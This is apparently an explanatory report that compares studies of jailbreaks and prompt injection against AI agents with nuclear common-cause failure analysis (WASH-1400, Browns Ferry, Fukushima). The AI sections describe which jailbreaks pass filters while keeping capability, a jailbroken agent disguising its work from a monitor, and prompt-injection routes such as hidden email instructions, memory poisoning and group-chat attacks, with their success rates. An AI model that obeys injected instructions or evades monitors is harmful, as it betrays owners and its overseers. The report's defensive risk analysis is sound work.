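*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the jailbreak tax persists in more capable models. The researchers, all at Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and asked harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten wordings for each jailbreak and kept the best result, since a real attacker would also look for the most effective wording. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy across all 28.

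| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% | 74.2% → 56.6% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| Hazardous biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% → 32.7% | 61.5% → 48.8% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% | 62.0% → 55.0% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Genetic cloning | 57.6% → 39.7% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
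| Average share of accuracy lost | 33.1% | 18.6% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions, and the average loss without them is about 3.5%. The jailbroken model still outscored an unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 on every set of questions, so an attacker may do better with a strong model that has been jailbroken than with a weaker one that never refuses.

An attacker can also choose which jailbreak to use, so an average over 28 of them doesn't represent what an attacker would face. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters, but the automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 does. On the three models with these filters, it got 92–100% of a set of harmful biology prompts through and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Another jailbreak got 84% through on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10–14%. Others got up to 92% through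 but reduced accuracy by about a third. Multiplying the share of prompts that got through by the share of accuracy retained gives about 74% for the jailbreak with the 84% rate and at most about 62% for these others, so a higher bypass rate doesn't necessarily make a jailbreak more useful.

Even this calculation assumes that bypass and accuracy are independent. The bypass rates come from 25 harmful prompts and the accuracy figures from harmless questions. A filter that reads the model's answer is less likely to block a useless answer, so the answers that got through may have been worse than average, but Zhu and colleagues didn't grade their quality.

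They also ran a preliminary test of an agent, using a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by between 1.7% and 75.6%, with an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. For some of the jailbreaks, the agent had to disguise its work from a monitor throughout, but it often lapsed. A real monitor would therefore have caught many of these attempts, although a more skilled attacker might find a jailbreak that lowers the score less.

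### Why the results differ

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking reduced capability about as much in larger models as in smaller ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lost much less. The two studies mostly cover different ranges of ability. The largest LLaMA model scored 82.8% on hazardous biology, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The loss may start to shrink only above that level.

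The studies also used different jailbreaks. Most of those in the 2026 study disguise the request, and stronger models are better at working out what it says. The most damaging ones in the 2025 study reword the request, and a stronger model may not be able to recover something important that the rewording removes or distorts.

The studies also treat refusals differently. Nikolić and colleagues leave out questions the model refused, whereas Zhu and colleagues, in the later study, divide the number of correct answers by the total number of questions asked. If a jailbreak makes a harmless question look suspicious and the model refuses to answer, Zhu and colleagues therefore count the refusal as lost capability.

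The jailbroken agents in AgentHarm kept most of their abilities, while the Anthropic agent lost 40%. AgentHarm used short tasks and didn't require the agent to hide anything from a monitor. The Anthropic tasks were open-ended, and the agent had to plan, delegate work to other agents and put together an answer, so a jailbreak could interfere at more points.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak makes a model less capable unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. Without such a test, using the unrestricted score is a cautious assumption, although the Claude 3 Opus result shows that the product can still be too low. The red-team scores in the UK example safety case avoid much of this problem because they reflect both the bypass and the quality of the help.

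In data from a public jailbreaking competition, Davies found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models lose less capability when jailbroken, and developers can't expect them to be enough harder to jailbreak to make up for that.

### What simulated tools leave untested

AgentHarm's tools are short programs that imitate services such as email and web search. Emails always arrive, and the right search returns a page prepared for the task. Real services might require identification, close the account or block a payment, and a seller might be a fraud. A high score shows that the agent chose sensible actions in the right order, but not whether action controls would have stopped them or whether the plan would have worked on a real target. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated tools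 make the tasks easier and less realistic.

The test could also understate what an attacker can do. The user sends one message and can't correct the agent afterwards, and the main results are based on one attempt per task. When the researchers gave jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet five attempts at each task and kept the best, its score rose from 65.1% to 79.7%.

Some later benchmarks use more realistic environments. *AgentHazard* (2026) uses a sandbox where agents carry out tasks whose steps each look plausible but are harmful in combination. This lets evaluators check whether an agent's commands run, which they can't do with simulated tools. The sandbox still doesn't include a bank that might question a payment or a victim who might become suspicious.

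## MATRA: attack trees for a personal AI agent

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to include action controls in attack trees and demonstrates it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger introduced OpenClaw in late January 2026, according to *Securing Agentic AI* (Brauchler, 2026). *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports over 220,000 installations.

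The example is a fictional online booking platform run by one developer. The developer instructs the agent through the chat app Telegram and lets it answer customer support emails, run commands, browse the web and use the database of customers, bookings and invoices. The agent runs without a sandbox, as is the default in OpenClaw.

The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. Unlike a jailbreak, this doesn't require the attacker to be the agent's user. The harmful step may look like ordinary office work, such as sending an email, so the model may have no obvious reason to refuse.

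### From assets to entry points

MATRA has four stages. The analyst first maps how data moves through the system and where it crosses between trusted and untrusted parts, and identifies which assets need protection. The booking business has seven, including the database, the login credentials and the developer's messaging accounts.

Next, the analyst asks the owner how bad it would be if someone exposed each asset, altered it or blocked access to it. The owner rates each impact Low, Moderate or High. Van hamme and colleagues consider a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents, and identify nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with High impact.

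In the third stage, the analyst draws a tree for each scenario, with four levels:

- **Impact:** the harm itself, such as customers' personal data leaving the business.
- **Objectives:** what the attacker must achieve, such as manipulating the model and getting the data out. These meet at an AND gate.
- **Techniques:** alternative ways to achieve an objective, such as prompt injection.
- **Entry points:** the places in this particular system where a technique could work, such as the support inbox. Van hamme and colleagues call these attack vectors.

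The techniques come from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems, and the analyst keeps only those that the system's design makes possible. The fourth stage is scoring.

### Highest within an objective, lowest across objectives

Each entry point gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the step requires, so an unskilled attacker is a High fit for an easy step and a Low fit for a hard one. The other rating is the chance that the step still succeeds given the controls in place. A lookup table combines them into a likelihood:

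| Capability fit | Remaining chance Low | Remaining chance Moderate | Remaining chance High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

An objective's likelihood is the highest among its entry points, because an attacker will choose the easiest. The scenario's likelihood is the lowest among its objectives, because the attacker must achieve all of them. Risk is likelihood times impact, each scored 1 (Low), 2 (Moderate) or 3 (High), so it runs from 1 to 9.

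Taking the lowest value gives very different results from multiplying probabilities. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance of success, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but the lowest value is 50%. The gap widens as the number of steps grows. SaferAI's ransomware model multiplies the probabilities of nine steps to get a 6.4% chance of success without AI, while taking the lowest of the nine would give 50%.

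Taking the lowest value among required steps is cautious, since the steps can't all succeed more often than the least likely one does. It is exact if the other steps succeed whenever the least likely one does. Taking the highest value among alternatives can understate the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker can try five entry points, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83%, but the highest value is 30%.

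Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may understate risk when several moderate paths interact. As a partial remedy, they recommend also looking at the full attack surface, which includes all feasible entry points, not just the easiest path. They leave a formal method for combining uncertain ratings to future work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a Bayesian network for this, but that requires probability estimates, which MATRA avoids.

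### Getting customer data out

In the main example, a customer with little technical skill sends a support email containing hidden instructions. If the attack works, the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them outside the business. The attacker has to both manipulate the model and get the data out.

OpenClaw has several channels for sending data out, including commands that connect to the internet, emails and the agent's chat replies. A sandbox without network access closes the command channel but not email or chat, because those tools run outside it. To close those too, Van hamme and colleagues add an allow-list of email recipients and a filter that cleans the agent's replies.

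| Controls | Manipulating the model | Getting data out | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | High | High | High | 9 |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox, recipient allow-list and cleaned output | High | Low | Low | 3 |

The sandbox doesn't change the score because the attacker can switch channels. It would show up only in the wider view, as fewer open entry points. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays High throughout because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that the most effective controls limit what a manipulated agent can do.

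The scores only rank the risks, so a fall from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that the expected damage has dropped by two thirds. A scenario with High impact can't score below 3, however good the controls are.

The risk score of 3 may also be too low. The browser runs outside the sandbox as well, and neither of the added controls clearly restricts what it can send. If data could leave through the browser just as easily, the risk would still be 9.

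The result also depends on the attacker. Under the published tables, the risk can fall to 3 only if sending the data out requires more than basic skill, which makes the unskilled customer a Moderate fit. A competitor, whom Van hamme and colleagues rate as more skilled, would be a High fit for the same step. In the lookup table, a High fit always has at least a Moderate likelihood, so the same controls would leave the competitor's risk at 6.

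One of the paper's other scenarios seems to overlook this. In it, a competitor manipulates the agent into overloading the database, and limits on database queries cut the risk from 9 to 3. According to the tables, the risk should fall only to 6 unless overloading the database takes a high level of skill, which seems doubtful.

### An accident with the database

MATRA also covers accidents, so the same diagram can serve as a fault tree. In the paper's example, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent's command omits the unpaid condition, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers get incorrect cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

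This harm involves no attacker, but it requires the model to make a mistake and the mistaken command to take effect. Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of the mistake Moderate and the likelihood that the command takes effect High, since the agent can change anything in the database. Because both must happen, the harm takes the lower rating, Moderate, which combines with High impact to give a risk of 6. If the agent has a read-only database role, the likelihood that the command takes effect falls to Low and the risk falls to 3.

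The 6 and the 3 are both based on the impact rating for a deliberate attack. The paper's impact table rates accidental corruption of the database as Moderate, but the method gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. With the rating for accidental corruption, the risk would fall from 4 to 2.

A read-only role also stops the agent from doing what the developer asked, because cancelling a booking means changing a record. The agent's workspace contains a file of database credentials, so the role helps only if the agent can't log in with those instead. The paper also suggests having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent, which keeps the agent useful but depends on that person noticing the mistake.

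All of these scores are expert ratings, not test results. Nobody sent the fictional business a malicious email or measured how often the agent writes a faulty database command. Van hamme and colleagues try to limit subjectivity by using coarse scales and showing the rating for each entry point so readers can challenge it. They suggest red-team results or records from real use could improve the ratings.

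### Borrowing scores from known software flaws

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) also take the highest value at an OR gate and the lowest at an AND gate, but they get their starting values from published ratings of software flaws. Their example is a healthcare assistant that uses a language model and can access patients' records. They draw trees for three goals: interfering with medical care, leaking records and blocking access to them.

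For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a known flaw that resembles it and take that flaw's exploitability score from the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score depends on whether an attacker can act remotely, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something. A simple remote attack that needs no access or help from a user scores 3.89. They add a fixed 3.60 for impact and round up, which gives this attack 7.5 out of 10.

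They then recalculate the score with different controls. The table shows the results for prompt injection, where an attacker first has to gain a foothold and then deliver the instructions.

| Controls | Gaining a foothold | Delivering instructions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 |
| Protect every foothold | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 |
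| Clean and separate inputs | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect every foothold and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval makes no difference to the final score once every foothold is protected. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as useful because it discourages a company from paying twice for the same protection. But human approval would reduce the chance of harm if it stopped some of the attacks that got past the other controls, and the lowest-value rule leaves that benefit out of the score.

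The scores also don't distinguish well between attacks. Thirteen of the 15 main branches in the three trees score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to their choice of easy remote attacks and serious impacts, and put more weight on how scores change when someone adds a control.

Because the numbers are based on published ratings, another analyst can check them more easily than MATRA's, although someone still has to judge which flaw resembles which step. Some of the rules are questionable. Delivering the instructions counts as complex if most of the footholds are complex to gain, even though an attacker needs only the easiest one. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume high complexity in a tie and call this conservative, but it makes the attack look harder and so lowers the estimated risk.

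### Testing one control at a time

The security consultant Christian Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, sets out a way to replace assumptions in a tree with test results. (Bruce Schneier, who popularised attack trees, is a different person.) The procedure has six steps:

1. Start with an attack tree that shows the controls on each path.
2. Choose the points that matter most.
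3. Define what each control should do and what would count as failure.
4. Test the control directly, without first getting past the earlier ones.
5. Put the result back into the tree and check which paths it affects.
6. Update the risk assessment, and repeat important tests when the system changes.

Good points to test include those where many paths meet and those where a single control is the only barrier. Schneider also recommends testing controls that are meant to back each other up, and AI-based filters, which work only some of the time. Evidence from past attacks can help set priorities. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) used an attack's maturity as a proxy for its real-world likelihood. Schneider explains that MITRE's maturity scale distinguishes between attacks shown only in research, attacks that worked in red-team exercises, and attacks seen in real incidents. A new attack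 starts low on this scale even if it is easy to carry out.

Schneider's example is an email assistant with five layers of controls between a malicious email and stolen data. One control is a classifier that checks whether the agent has strayed from its task. Schneider assumes, for illustration, that it stops 85% of attempts, so a 15% pass rate applies to every path through the classifier. Later on the path, a person has to approve outgoing emails, but in testing, the approval screen turns out to show only the proposed action and not what led to it. The reviewer therefore has little chance of spotting an attack, and the path is less well protected than it appeared in the tree.

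Schneider warns that multiplying the bypass rates along the path makes the layers of defence look stronger than they are when the same inputs defeat two controls. This is the common-cause problem again, and testing each control separately won't reveal it unless the testers compare which inputs got through.

The rates can be imprecise. Schneider considers 30 to 50 attempts enough for a rough estimate at a low-impact point. If the true bypass rate is 15%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way with 40 attempts, and about 4 points with 300. Even a precise rate describes only the inputs the testers tried, and an attacker with an automated tool could try thousands of variations and keep the ones that work.

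To use these results in MATRA, an analyst would still have to convert them to likelihood ratings. MATRA doesn't attach percentages to these ratings, so the analyst would have to decide whether a 15% bypass rate is Low or Moderate, and that choice could change the final risk from 3 to 6.

Schneider doesn't think direct tests are enough for the most serious paths. These tests start from the assumption that the attacker has already reached the control, and they can miss problems caused by the agent's memory, the order in which it uses tools, or timing. Schneider therefore requires whole-path tests for these paths as well. Schneider also labels each point in the tree by its evidence, from "assumed" to "end-to-end validated" and "regression-tested" (tested across several versions of the system).

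### Testing whole paths

Wang and colleagues tested two-stage attacks on a live OpenClaw agent connected to real email and payment services. An attacker first planted harmful content in files that the agent keeps between sessions, and a later request triggered a harmful action, such as an improper refund or deleted data. The researchers tested the stages separately as well as the whole path. To measure the second stage on its own, they planted the content themselves.

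The table shows results for attacks on the files that describe the agent's owner and rules. The last three columns compare the product of the two stages' success rates, the lower of those rates, and the measured success rate of the whole attack.

| Model | Planting succeeds | Harm follows | Product | Lower value | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
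| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 60.8% | 33.1% |

For all four models, the product is closer to the actual success rate than the lower value is, though it is still 10 percentage points too high for GPT-5.4. This may be because an agent records a weaker version of the planted content than the researchers inserted. Taking the lower value overstates the success rate for every model and nearly doubles it for Opus 4.6. MATRA combines coarse ratings instead of percentages, so these results don't test it directly, but they show how cautious the lower-value rule can be at an AND gate.

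Wang and colleagues also found that a control's strength can depend heavily on the attack path. On Sonnet 4.5, a safety checklist cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's memory from 89.2% to 17.5%. Attacks that used installed add-ons still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because add-ons can run code without first passing it through the model. A single bypass rate for the checklist would hide this difference.

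Another defence told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its own files. This cut the average success rate of planting from 87% to 5%, but no model then made more than 13.2% of the legitimate updates, compared with 100% before. A risk score based only on blocked attacks would leave out this loss.

A test can also start partway along a path. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, inserted attacks at chosen points in an AI research assistant made by NVIDIA and scored their effect from 0 to 1 at three later stages. For attacks hidden in documents or web pages, the average score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 as the assistant revised its report. For harmful requests from the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. The later stages therefore gave some protection against hidden instructions but none against a malicious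 user.

This approach shows where an attack loses strength, which a pass or fail at the end can't. It leaves out the chance that the assistant would have found the attacker's document, so the results assume that it did. The AI judge's scoring was also imperfect, exactly matching a human's score on 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested complete attacks on OpenClaw, using real email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that the researchers controlled. They ran 169 prompt injection cases against each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded.

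These averages combine entry points with very different success rates. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded against every model. The most resistant model's 10.7% average represents 18 successes in 169 attacks, so only 3 of the 154 attacks through other routes succeeded. An attacker who can post in a group chat has no reason to use those other routes, so MATRA's rule of taking the highest value is a better guide here than the average.

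Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming material and a control that checks each action before the agent takes it. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the two together stopped every harmful action in the test and interrupted only 1% of 899 actions during ordinary work. Zhao and colleagues designed the defence for this benchmark and warn against treating the result as a general claim about safety. Some of the stopped actions went to a person for review. These count as successes for the defence, so the result also depends on the reviewer rejecting them.

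## Nuclear reactors: one cause that disables several safeguards

Nuclear engineers would recognize Christian Schneider's warning against multiplying bypass rates. A reactor has several systems to stop its fuel from melting, many of them with spares, so a serious accident usually requires several failures at once. The chance of this is tiny if the failures are independent, but it may not be if one cause can produce them all.

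In the early 1970s, no American commercial reactor of the kind then in use had melted down, so nobody could measure how often meltdowns happened. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The project took about 60 people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975, published the results that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400 after its document number. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which for 100 reactors would mean one core melt every 200 years on average.

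### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Rasmussen's team laid out the possible accidents with event trees, which branch forward from an initiating event, and used fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. In the study's simplified example, a large pipe carrying cooling water breaks. What happens next depends on electric power, the emergency core cooling system, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and the building itself. Each of these four can work or fail, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sequences.

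But the failures are not independent, because the other systems need electric power. The eight sequences that begin with a power failure therefore collapse into one, in which every system fails, leaving nine sequences in total.

Removing the impossible sequences greatly raises the estimated chance of the worst outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four systems fails one time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing after a pipe break would be one in a trillion. But losing power disables the other three, so the chance is at least one in 1,000.

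The team then drew a fault tree for the power failure. The safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current for the controls that switch it on. Losing either causes the power failure, so an OR gate joins the two losses. If each is lost with probability 0.001, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the plant's diesel generators. It is lost only if both sources fail, so an AND gate joins those failures. The analysts kept dividing failures in this way until they reached parts such as pumps and valves, for which they had failure records.

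### Looking for shared causes

Engineers who used these methods before 1972 often got failure rates so low that they contradicted everyday experience. Rasmussen's team warned that assuming that failures were independent could lead to serious errors, and put a lot of work into finding what they called common mode failures.

While drawing the trees, the analysts looked for hardware that several systems shared. When they added probabilities, they checked whether the same person operated several components, whether a plant would take them out of service for testing at the same time, and whether steam or radiation from the accident could damage them all. They also calculated how much difference an undiscovered shared cause could make, and rechecked the components where it would be large. Finally, engineers re-examined the accident sequences that contributed most to the risk.

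The search was thorough, but a team can include only the shared causes it thinks of. A shared cause that the team had treated as unimportant nearly led to a meltdown seven months before the final report appeared.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall after running extra cables through it. One of them held a candle to the temporary seal to check for air leaks, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*. The polyurethane seal caught fire, and the flames spread to the cables.

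The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and knocked out all the emergency core cooling equipment for one reactor and much of it for a second, as Taylor and McGrattan (2025) report in *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions*. The plant had two separate divisions of safety equipment so that one could take over if the other failed, but operators saw circuits failing in both, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Even undamaged pumps would have been useless without the cables that powered and controlled them.

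The operators shut down the first reactor about half an hour after the fire started. This stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel kept producing heat and the cooling water kept boiling away. Five and a half hours into the accident, they had lost control of all 11 valves that kept the pressure low. The only water still going in came from a pump meant for the control rods. The pump was too small to keep the core covered for long, but workers repaired the valves in time.

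*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that the plant had violated rules on keeping cables apart, which exist to stop one fire from disabling redundant systems. A fault tree based on the plant's design would have shown more separation than the plant actually had.

Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final report and put the chance that such a fire would lead to a core melt at about one in 300. Lewis and colleagues objected to how the team calculated this. Four of the valves had failed after five and a half hours. The team treated that time as the average of a random failure time, which implied a 63% chance that the valves would fail sooner. But the valves ran on compressed air and stopped when it ran out. The team's method would give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol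 about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

### What the Lewis review found

The NRC set up the review group in 1977 after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study. Its chairman was Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, and its seven members included critics and defenders of the study. They considered the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and thought the NRC should use it more, but they were much less satisfied with the study's numbers.

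The review group couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. Poor treatment of shared causes had probably lowered the estimate, but giving plant staff little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry, had raised it. The study gave its uncertainty as a factor of five in either direction, and the group was certain that this was too small. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

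The most heated argument was about how the team estimated the effect of shared causes when it couldn't calculate this directly. It took a value between a low estimate and a high one. In one case, the team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000.

- **Low estimate:** the rods fail independently, so the chance is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion.
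- **High estimate:** in 1% of the cases where one rod fails, all three do, so the chance is 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.
- **Value used:** the square root of the product of the two estimates, which is one in a billion.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The low estimate leaves out the problem the team was trying to measure, yet it lowers the answer to a thousandth of the high estimate. An ordinary average of the two estimates is about one in two million, 500 times the team's answer.

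The group preferred an analysis based on experience. In 659 reactor-years, NRC staff had found one case in which a reactor's whole emergency shutdown system was out of action, discovered during a test in Germany. If plants test the system monthly, such a fault goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance that the system is broken when needed is about 6 in 100,000, four or five times the study's estimate. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain too, but it does include the effect of the shared cause, whatever it was.

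Operating experience provided little evidence about the rate of core melts. The largest American commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without one. With 95% confidence, this rules out only rates above about one per 100 reactor-years, which is 200 times the study's estimate. Frank von Hippel, one of the group's members, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the true rate was far below that limit.

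The group also criticized the executive summary, the part that most people read. The summary compared reactors with other dangers and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a given year. Lewis and colleagues thought it underemphasized the uncertainty in the probabilities and didn't convey how bad an accident could be.

### The NRC changes its position

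When the NRC announced the study in 1975, it had called it "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review group's findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it didn't regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send out the study only with a copy of the Lewis report.

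The NRC still let its staff use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, where an error that affects both sides may do less harm. Staff could estimate a system's absolute chance of failure only if they had enough data and either quantified the uncertainty or made the analysis conservative. The study's probabilities could not be the main basis for any decision.

### The beta factor

Analysts still needed a way to include shared causes in their calculations, and many have used the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables every redundant copy. The beta factor, β, is the fraction in the second group. The high estimate for the control rods was in effect a beta factor of 0.01.

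Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, either of which can do the job, and each fails with probability Q = 0.01 when needed. If β is 0.1, a shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each pump also fails on its own with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The chance that both fail is therefore:

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If the two pumps failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, about a tenth of the figure above. Once one pump has failed, the other has about an 11% chance of failing too, instead of 1%.

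The model also shows how little a plant gains by adding more copies of the same thing:

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |

A third pump would make the system 100 times safer if the pumps failed independently, but it makes almost no difference if one failure in ten has a cause that disables all of them. A pump of a different design, or one in a different room, would help more if it removed some of the shared causes. The beta-factor model exaggerates the problem somewhat when there are three or more copies, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. More detailed models allow for causes that disable only some.

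### Where the fraction comes from

Analysts estimate beta from records of past failures. If plants have reported 100 failures of a certain kind of pump, and ten of these occurred in five events where a shared cause disabled both pumps in a pair, beta is 10/100, or 0.1. Someone has to judge whether two failures had the same cause when the records don't make this clear.

Even with perfect records, five events are too few to estimate beta precisely. A long-run average of anywhere from about two to about 12 events could plausibly produce five, so beta could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.23. The chance that both pumps fail depends almost entirely on beta, so it is nearly as uncertain.

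One plant rarely has enough failures of its own, so analysts combine records from many plants. They then have to judge whether a failure at another plant could happen at theirs. A maintenance mistake might happen anywhere, while a design fault may affect only one manufacturer's pumps. Plants also correct the causes they discover, so an old record can overstate the danger from a known fault, and it contains no information about faults that haven't yet appeared.

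The rarest shared causes are the hardest to estimate and can matter most. A fire or flood that destroys a whole set of safety equipment may never have happened in the period the records cover, and a beta calculated from ordinary pump failures won't include it. Such causes also give little warning, as Lewis and colleagues explain. Suppose an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100. In 10,000 trials, engineers would see each failure about 100 times, with only a 1% chance of the accident, so they could learn a lot before it happened. But a shared cause can produce all three failures the first time it occurs.

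The review group therefore thought the main protection had to be dealing with the causes themselves. Most were already known, and the group listed fires, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions, large electrical failures, human error, storms, and floods, including tsunamis.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, 33 years after the review, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The resulting tsunami flooded the plant's backup power equipment, and three reactor cores melted.

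In the study's fault tree for electric power, alternating current is lost only if both the grid and the diesel generators fail. At Fukushima, a single earthquake led to both failures, even though the two systems have little in common. A beta factor for the generators wouldn't have included this, because it describes failures among identical components, and the grid is a different kind of system.

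An invented example shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose a plant loses grid power once every ten years and has two generators with the same failure probability and beta factor as the pumps above. It would lose all alternating current about once every 9,000 years. If an earthquake and tsunami big enough to knock out both the grid and the generators also struck once every 1,000 years, the plant would lose all alternating current about once every 900 years, and a third generator in the same place would hardly help.

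The analyst would have to estimate how often such a tsunami occurs. No plant has run for close to 1,000 years, so the estimate has to come from historical records and geological traces of past floods. This evidence is different in kind from records of pump failures, and the estimate may be wrong by a large factor.

Fukushima also showed that reactors at the same site can fail together. If three reactors each had a one in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown in a given year, and the meltdowns were independent, the chance of all three melting down in the same year would be one in 8 trillion.

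### What the trees were good for

The Reactor Safety Study was better at identifying dangerous kinds of accident than at estimating how often they would happen. It found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that require a reactor to shut down) contributed a lot to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. In March 1979, two months after the NRC's policy statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study hadn't predicted that particular accident, but it had drawn attention to its two main causes, a small leak and human error.

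The analysis also led to repairs. It found that the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt in one of the two main reactor types was a problem with check valves, which let water flow only one way. By the time of the Lewis review, the problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors. Finding it required only enough accuracy to see that this path to a core melt was more likely than the others, not an accurate estimate of the total risk.

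Some engineers defended the numbers as well. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on work by the power industry's research institute, argues that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated it, it did so by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in this conclusion, and such a tight limit is hard to accept when the treatment of a shared cause could change one of the study's results by a factor of 500. But that result was only one of many inputs, so an error in it would have changed the total by much less.

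Regulators still use the method, alongside rules aimed at particular shared causes. After Browns Ferry, the NRC required plant owners to show that a fire in any one room would leave at least one system able to cool the core, according to *Fire When Not Ready*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. The NRC now describes probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for such analysis, as a vital part of its work on reactor safety. It is still collecting data on cable fires. Taylor and McGrattan report that parts of the NRC's 2005 guidance on fire risk are unclear or uncertain, mainly for lack of experiments. They expect tests of how fire-retardant cable coatings perform as they age to finish in 2027.

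## Programs and AI models that fail on the same inputs

A spare copy of a program contains every mistake in the original, so it doesn't protect against those mistakes the way a spare pump protects against wear. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this problem. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden.

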